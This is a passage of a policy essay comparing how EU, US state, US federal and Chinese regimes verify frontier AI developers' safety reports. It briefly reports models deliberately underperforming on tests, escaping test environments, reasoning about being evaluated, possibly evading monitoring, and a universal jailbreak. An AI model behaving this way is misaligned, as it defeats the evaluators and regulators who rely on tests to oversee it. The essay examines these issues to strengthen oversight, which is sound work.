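The Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. This requirement applies even if no one has found fault with the developer's results. But the Code allows two exceptions, and the developer initially decides whether it qualifies for one.

The more important exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmark tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no change that would make harm materially more likely. The earlier model must either predate the Code or have gone through the developer's full risk assessment, with a report that the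 AI Office has received. The Office need not have checked that report, so a developer can skip outside testing of a new model based on a favourable report that nobody has verified.

The exception to outside evaluation is sensible for minor updates, because it saves scarce evaluators for models that are more likely to be dangerous. It should rarely cover new frontier models, because they normally beat their predecessors on benchmarks. The developer also has to justify the exception in the model report, so the AI Office can object. But a new model may look no more capable than the old one if the developer tests it carelessly or the model deliberately underperforms. The developer could then skip the outside evaluation that might have found the mistake.

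The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### When the Commission can test a model itself

The Act gives the Commission two powers to check what developers tell it. The first, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, is to demand a developer's documentation and any other information necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

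The second power is to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for using it. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, whether or not that information is sufficient.

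Summaries of the law can leave out the second ground. Mondaq, for example, says that the Office may conduct its own evaluation if the information it has gathered is insufficient, which suggests that this is the only ground.

Suppose a developer submits a complete and well-documented report that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. If the AI Office wanted to check whether the developer had met its duty to test the model properly, it could test the model itself only after requesting information and finding the answers insufficient. Article 92 doesn't define "insufficient", so the developer could argue that a complete answer is sufficient even if the Office doubts it. If the Office instead wanted to know whether the model is dangerous, it could test the model without first requesting information.

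Under the second ground, the Office may investigate "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Office. The words "in particular" make an alert a typical reason for an evaluation but not a requirement. On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and any request for access must include reasons. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, so the Office can evaluate less capable models only if it has insufficient information.

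The developer's report may matter more in practice than the law requires. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for information. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice. If the Office always starts with questions and tests a model only when the answers are bad, developers who give plausible answers will escape testing even when those answers are wrong.

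Once the European Commission decides to test a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows it to demand every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can ask for the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which questions the evaluators ask.

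The same regulation lets the Commission use outside experts. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

All of these powers are optional. Neither article requires the Commission to test any model or sets an audit rate, so the powers deter false reports only to the extent that developers expect the Commission to use them. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

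### The first information requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, who represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A Commission spokesman said the same day that requests had gone to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

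The later date may come from a LinkedIn post. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, posted about the Commission's actions on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

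Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission was treating silence as a reason to ask formally, which is reasonable when every developer is known to have the information. Exempting cooperative developers from formal requests is riskier if the Commission extends the practice to safety testing, because a developer that talks readily to the AI Office doesn't necessarily have a safer model. American environmental regulators inspected companies much less after the companies disclosed violations, even companies with poor records.

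On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which ones had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still didn't have an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing.

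According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions could uncover incidents that the developers know about and didn't report, but not incidents they missed. To find those, the Commission would need its own evaluation or evidence from victims. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are also possible.

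Virkkunen defends the Act by arguing that the most advanced models create risks on an entirely new scale. Some critics want stricter enforcement. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, with fines and removal from the market.

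Other critics think the rules already require too much. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Both complaints can be true, because a developer can face heavy paperwork that few officials have time to check.

### California's reports without routine checks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, all of which can appear in a system card.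 Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, even if the model is just as capable.

The framework partly creates a duty to test. The developer must say how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but it chooses the tests itself. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, although the law doesn't require it to use any.

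Developers give the state some information in confidence. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

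The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer also counts in some circumstances.

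OpenAI would probably not have to report the Hugging Face break-in to California unless the system had deceived the company in a way that pointed to a greater catastrophic risk. Under the European Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, and the AI Office should receive a report within five days.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, and the attorney general can sue developers that break the law. The law gives neither the right to test a model, but it preserves some evidence for an investigation. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

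Supporters of SB 53 argue that it produces evidence while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. They believe California's experience will help other governments decide what to require. According to a disclosure in the report, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

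The same report says that the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. This overstates the law, since SB 53 lets the state punish a false claim but provides no routine way to discover one. The report also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Critics who want stronger checks can point to these gaps. The law's supporters can reply that publishing claims makes them easier to challenge, and that researchers, journalists and competitors will challenge some of them. But outside researchers can test only the released model, and can't see how many tests the developer ran.

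### New York and Illinois

New York's law changed considerably after Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) described a law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit with appropriate redactions, and let state officials see their full safety protocols.

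Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity" and had agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the law closer to California's, which requires no such audit. Descriptions of the December version are therefore a poor guide to what New York will require.

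New York and California now have the same requirements for frameworks and public reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also define catastrophic risk the same way. New York differs mainly in who administers the law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, receive incident reports, and have the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk adds that the office and the attorney general will share enforcement.

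The power to write rules could make New York's law more useful to a reviewer than California's. If the office can specify what a risk summary must contain, it could ask for the number of runs and the exact version tested. New York's financial regulators also have long experience examining companies' records. A company that prefers California's approach could object that two states with the same statute may have different requirements. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how the office will use its powers.

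Ziosi reports that Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's. Rules like SB 53 have spread to three large states within about a year, so the lack of routine checking matters more than it would in one state.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal approach is almost the reverse of California's. It doesn't require developers to publish a risk report, but it does provide for testing before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release. The order provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days and for a classified benchmark, a set of tests that the government keeps secret. It rules out requiring developers to get a license before they release a model.

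These checks don't depend on what the developer has reported. A secret benchmark is also harder to game, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But the checks do require the developer's consent, and the company with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse. The government would at least know about a refusal and could treat it as bad news, in line with the theory of unravelling. That is more plausible now that every major American developer has a testing agreement with CAISI, because a company that withdrew would stand out.

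The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, so outsiders can't tell what participating developers agree to, which risks the tests cover, or how the government would respond to a bad result.

A voluntary system gives the government early access without holding up releases while officials work through a queue. Developers may also be franker with testers who can't punish them. But a developer can stop cooperating when a test is most likely to go badly, and secrecy makes this worse because neither the public nor Congress can see how often it happens. Publishing a list of which models the government tested, and for how long, would partly address this problem without revealing the benchmark.

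### Self-assessment and official testing in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Measures don't apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover most internal deployment.

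A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 explains how to do the self-assessment. Among other things, the company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also examine a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

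Article 17 mentions the assessment and the filing but not official testing. During the filing procedure, provincial officials test the model by asking it questions before the national regulator gives its decision. Article 19 also requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Officials can therefore use the company's report to see what to examine, but whether they examine it doesn't depend on the report.

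This is the only one of the five systems in which officials routinely test every covered service before the public can use it. Its supporters can fairly say that it relies less on developers' word. But much of the testing concerns political and other unlawful content, and critics see it as a form of censorship. A model could give acceptable answers to every political question and still help someone attack a power grid. The procedure shows that a government can require testing before launch, but passing it is little evidence about the severe risks that concern reviewers elsewhere.

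### What a false report costs

The maximum fines differ widely. Under the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for a false answer to the Commission. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In the inspection game, suppose as before that a check catches 80% of false reports, and that a developer caught lying gains nothing and pays the maximum fine. Even if the reviewer checks every report, the fine has to be at least a quarter of the gain to deter lying. With every report checked, California's $1 million fine would deter only lies worth up to $4 million, which is trivial for a frontier release, while the European fine would deter lies worth up to €2.4 billion. To deter a lie worth €100 million, the AI Office would have to check only about 18% of favourable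 reports.

These figures overstate European fines because they assume that the Commission always imposes the maximum. The fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The figures also understate the penalties for lying in California, where one misleading report might contain several violations. A developer caught lying could also lose customers and face private lawsuits or a federal inquiry.

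China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern the filing, set a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, for filing false materials. But the regulator can also cancel the filing, which matters much more to a company that wants to stay in the Chinese market.

The laws also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose careful tests missed a danger should therefore escape a penalty, but one that called its model safe without testing it might not. The European Commission can fine developers only for intentional or negligent breaches, so careless testing can be punishable there too. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

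Fines do little to deter lies that nobody is likely to discover. Because California does not routinely test models, employees may be the best source of evidence against a developer. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. An employee who has seen every run of a test can expose a misleading report without further access to the model.

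## When disclosures reach the reviewer and the public

Information about a model's risks, whether from the developer or a whistleblower, can affect only decisions that haven't been made when it arrives. Suppose a developer's staff notice in March that a half-trained model is unusually good at hacking. If they tell the reviewer then, the developer can still change the training or protect the model better against theft. If they wait until May, when the model is finished and about to go on sale, the reviewer can still press for a delay or stronger safeguards. By July, customers are using the model, and the developer can only fix or withdraw it.

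| When information arrives | Decisions it can still change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | What to train the model on, how to secure it, whether to continue | Nobody can test the finished model yet |
| At first internal use | Which staff and systems the model can reach, how closely to monitor it | Nobody has seen the model at work |
| Before release | Whether and when to release, to whom, with which safeguards | The model or its safeguards may still change |
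| With release | Whether customers adopt the model, what outside researchers examine | Too late for the release decision |
| After release | Repairs, new safeguards, withdrawal, the review of the next model | Harm may already have happened |
| On a fixed calendar | Whatever is open on that date, especially internal use | A model can come out between two reports |

Some facts are useful mainly if reviewers learn them early. In its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credited the company for not training the model against its written reasoning, because such training can push a model to conceal its intentions. A reviewer who learns just before release that a developer did train a model this way can ask for a delay, but can no longer trust the model's reasoning as evidence. METR also worried that future models might only be learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It thought a traditional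 pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Disclosures made in the weeks before release also come too late to influence decisions about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before giving it to staff widely, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). To influence that decision, an outside reviewer would have needed information before those 24 hours were over.

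A system card published on release day informs customers, journalists and researchers, and may help whoever reviews the next model, but it comes too late for the pre-release review of the model it describes. The developer can send the reviewer a draft beforehand, but the reviewer then needs to know whether the draft's results come from the final model.

Information disclosed after release is still useful if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. Nobody can recall copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded, so reviewers need to find more of its problems before release.

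### How long outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles published figures for how long METR had with several OpenAI models. The table adds SecureBio's four days with Astra. All five cases involve OpenAI, so they may not be typical of other developers.

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version of the model |
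| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Four business days |

Even three weeks of testing can leave little time to act on the results. METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had six days to understand it, fix it and have METR test the fix, unless it postponed the launch.

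This kind of problem arose with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute had found the jailbreak too late to verify the fix itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration.

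The June 2026 US executive order allows up to 30 days of government access to a model but does not guarantee it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The access comes before the model's release to "other trusted partners" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026), so there may be some time left before the public release. But the government cannot veto a launch (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so a bad result late in that period could persuade a developer to wait but couldn't force it to.

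When testers get access earlier, the version they test is less like the one the public will get. With 15 days, a tester could spend the first 12 on a nearly finished version and the last three rerunning the most important tests on the final one. This works only if the developer stops changing the model three days before launch.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a system card. Critics said this appeared to break several of its pledges, including commitments to the White House in 2023, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025). Three weeks after the preview, Google published a card that one governance expert called "meager", Fortune reported at the time. A longer report seems to have followed in late June. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card, according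 to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

OpenAI's "Pro" models are a less clear case. In March 2026 the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro without one. The blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) at first treated Pro as a separate, untested model. It later added that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that uses more computing to get better answers. If so, many of the published results still apply, but extra computing can bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI had run biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because the ordinary version was already near a risk threshold.

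A legal duty doesn't guarantee timely disclosure either. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted the training data summaries that European law requires. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model without a card may still have been tested. Google said that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But customers can't tell a well-tested model from an untested one without a card, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went without one for three weeks.

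### Reports tied to releases and reports tied to the calendar

Most disclosure happens at release because developers already write system cards then, and because a release is public, so anyone can notice if the card is missing. But developers are usually in a hurry to launch, and they tend to rush anything that delays it. A safety researcher with a report due the next day will finish writing it instead of investigating an odd result.

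Reports tied to releases also miss much of what happens inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, including to the company's code and training systems. A developer can avoid a release-based duty by using its best model only internally, which may be riskier than releasing it.

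Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a regular report on all of a developer's internal models. Their first questions would include how far these models' abilities differ from those of public models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. METR has tried something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. A second one ran from August to October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

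The main objection to reports issued on a fixed schedule is that a model can appear between two of them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither it nor METR's review of it applied to Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This is likely to happen often. If a developer reports every 90 days and uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, there is a 47% chance (42/90) that a report will fall within those six weeks.

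Outside checks of a periodic report add further delay. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

Charnock and colleagues would combine the two approaches by requiring a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A report on a system that had barely changed could mostly reaffirm the previous one. They accept that frequent changes could lead to rushed work, as releases do. Kwon and Casper observe another difficulty: under current rules, the developer usually decides which changes are significant, and it can treat each of many small changes as immaterial.

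Suppose an internal model solved 4 of 100 hacking tasks in its last report and gains one task a week from small updates. If a rule requires a new report only when a single update adds five tasks, the developer never has to report, and the model reaches the 20-task limit after 16 weeks. A quarterly report would show 17 tasks, and the model would be well past the limit by the next one. If the rule instead measures change from the last reported version, the developer has to report after five weeks. A reviewer should therefore measure change from the last version it examined.

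### How reports go stale

A report also becomes less reliable as the developer moves on to new models. Using old results for a new model is reasonable if the two are similar and the old one was comfortably below the danger level. METR did this openly for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in certain ways, and then checked that the new model was such an improvement. It looked for changes in the model's design, training incentives and access to tools that would affect risk, and measured the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time. That length was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

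In July 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, relying partly on its earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall. That is stronger evidence than an assessment of a weaker model, although a model can be less capable overall and still more dangerous in one respect.

Google's use of old results is harder to judge. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model all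 along. The longer reasoning may explain part of the higher score, but Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, whatever the cause.

Developers sometimes revise a report while outsiders are still reviewing it. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received a revised version on 3 March. It published reviews of both versions on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

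### The "Silent Updates" study

A developer can also change a model after release without giving it a new name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. The developer can retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust the filters that block harmful requests, or send some questions to a cheaper model.

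The study covered nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One researcher scored each company on up to 29 questions, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary access to the models. A second researcher checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero.

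| What outsiders could find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model versions | 9 |
| Safety results in figures | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to verify that the model in use is the one tested | 0 |

The companies publish plenty of safety results but don't let outsiders link them to the model in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, uses general names for the models it tested, while customers can select versions by date, and the card doesn't say which date goes with which results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Most companies announce new models, but few describe changes in the behaviour of existing ones. (The paper gives the number that do as four in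 its text and three in its scores.)

The study doesn't show that any company secretly replaced a tested model with a more dangerous one. It covers only public information, so a regulator with access to a developer's records might be able to link the tested model to the released one. This is also technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later request exactly the same version.

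Abraham and Bucknall propose a different duty for each of three kinds of change to a model. A large change in ability or in how often the model refuses requests would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a filter or a tool the model can use, would require the developer to log and disclose it within a set time. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that companies could keep behaviour steady on the test prompts while it changes elsewhere.

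The component rule may be the most useful for a reviewer because a developer knows when it has changed a filter but may not notice a new ability in its model. But developers change components like filters often, so the reviewer would need a way to pick the important notices out of hundreds.

### What Boeing told the regulator about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous an outdated disclosure can be. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of older 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. Early in the certification process, Boeing described MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a modest addition to an existing system, for rare high-speed manoeuvres. MCAS would activate only when sensors detected both a steep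 angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Given that description, the FAA had little reason to focus on MCAS.

In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could activate without a high g-force. This meant that one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set it off. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

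The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The month Boeing made the change, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. A House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

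The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Bad sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials, although a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

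An AI developer could create a similar gap without deceiving anyone. Suppose it reports hacking tests on a model with no internet access, and a different team gives the model a web browser a month before launch. The report still describes the tests accurately, but it no longer describes the product being launched. Requiring developers to report such changes would help, provided the notice reaches the official who relied on the original report. Some FAA staff knew about the change to MCAS, but the people who most needed to know did not.

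### When publishing a test spoils it

Publishing the details of a safety test lets outsiders judge how good the test was. It also puts the test requests on the internet, where developers collect training data. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and a reviewer tests it on 100 requests, 50 of which are public. If the model has learned from training data to refuse all 50 public ones, it will refuse 90 of the 100 and look safer than it is. The reviewer can detect this by scoring the two halves separately, since the model will refuse 100% of the public requests and 80% of the private ones.

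On a test of dangerous knowledge, by contrast, a model that has seen the answers looks more dangerous than it is. This error could delay the release of a safe model but wouldn't let a dangerous one through.

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section on this. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, the company stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data in that later card.

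A developer can also aim for a published pass mark. xAI's safety framework said the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a public test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models, and that it later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. One score just inside the limit doesn't prove that xAI trained the model to pass, but a reviewer would want to see how the model did on similar questions that xAI had never seen.

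Keeping every test secret would prevent this but would also stop outsiders from finding flaws in the tests. A reviewer could publish its methods and a few sample questions, keep the rest private, and publish the full set when it is no longer in use.

### When developers know the date of the check

Checks on predictable dates have a similar weakness, and American air pollution monitoring provides good evidence of it. Many stations measure fine particles on only one day in six, and the EPA has published the dates a year ahead. The EPA's 1993 figures put the cost of this schedule at about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. A six-day cycle doesn't match the working week or anything else that affects the air, so monitored days should be no cleaner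 than the rest.

Air was 1.6% cleaner on average on monitored days than on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good. The gap disappeared when a monitor closed, and Zou found no such pattern around stations that measured every day. Cities were also 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less. This suggests that some local governments, which face penalties if their county fails to meet the limit, helped cause the gap.

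The EPA Office of Inspector General's follow-up, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), found that from 2014 to 2020 pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days around stations that measured every third day. The result was inconclusive for stations that measured every sixth day, the kind Zou studied. Pollution was also about 4% higher when stations that normally measured every day were out of service, which the published monitoring calendar can't explain. Local agencies may have switched monitors off on high-pollution days, or events such as wildfires may have both raised pollution and disrupted the monitors. The inspector general found no proof of wrongdoing at any particular site, but the EPA agreed to restrict access to the calendar.

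The EPA chose a fixed cycle of checks partly because a random one would be more expensive to administer. Random dates would have prevented polluters from planning around the checks, without adding any more of them. AI reviews are even more predictable, since a developer knows its own launch date and when each quarter ends. The developer could assign extra staff to monitoring for those few weeks and move them back afterwards. A reviewer could make this less worthwhile by adding a few unannounced checks of the model that customers or staff are using.

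An AI model may also behave differently when it is being checked. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A surprise check helps only if it looks like ordinary use to both the model and the developer.

### Early and confidential, or late and public

A confidential report before release can change the release decision and include details useful to attackers or competitors. Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to be more open when a bad finding won't immediately damage their reputation. But outsiders can't correct errors in a confidential report. Pilots might have questioned the design of MCAS, but most didn't learn it existed until after the first crash.

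A public report on release day comes too late to stop the release, but it lets many more people look for mistakes and hold the developer to what it reported. If a regulator had to choose between an early confidential report and a public one on release day, it should choose the confidential report for catastrophic risks, because a later report can't undo the harm. For faults the developer can easily repair after release, the public report may be more useful.

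A regulator can ask for both private and public disclosure, and METR's periodic exercise works roughly this way. METR gives each company a private report, then writes a public one that includes non-public information only if the companies approve it. Their approval protects secrets but also gives them some control over what the public learns. For models that are not yet public, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that openness can conflict with security, and asks developers to publish their policies on testing and internal use rather than everything about the models.

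The public version would be easier to trust if it gave the date the reviewer received the confidential report, the exact model version that report described, and any changes since then. Attackers would learn little from these facts. On the day it files the confidential report, the developer could also publish the report's digital fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. If the developer later changed even one word, the code would no longer match.

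## Who checks, with what access, and who pays

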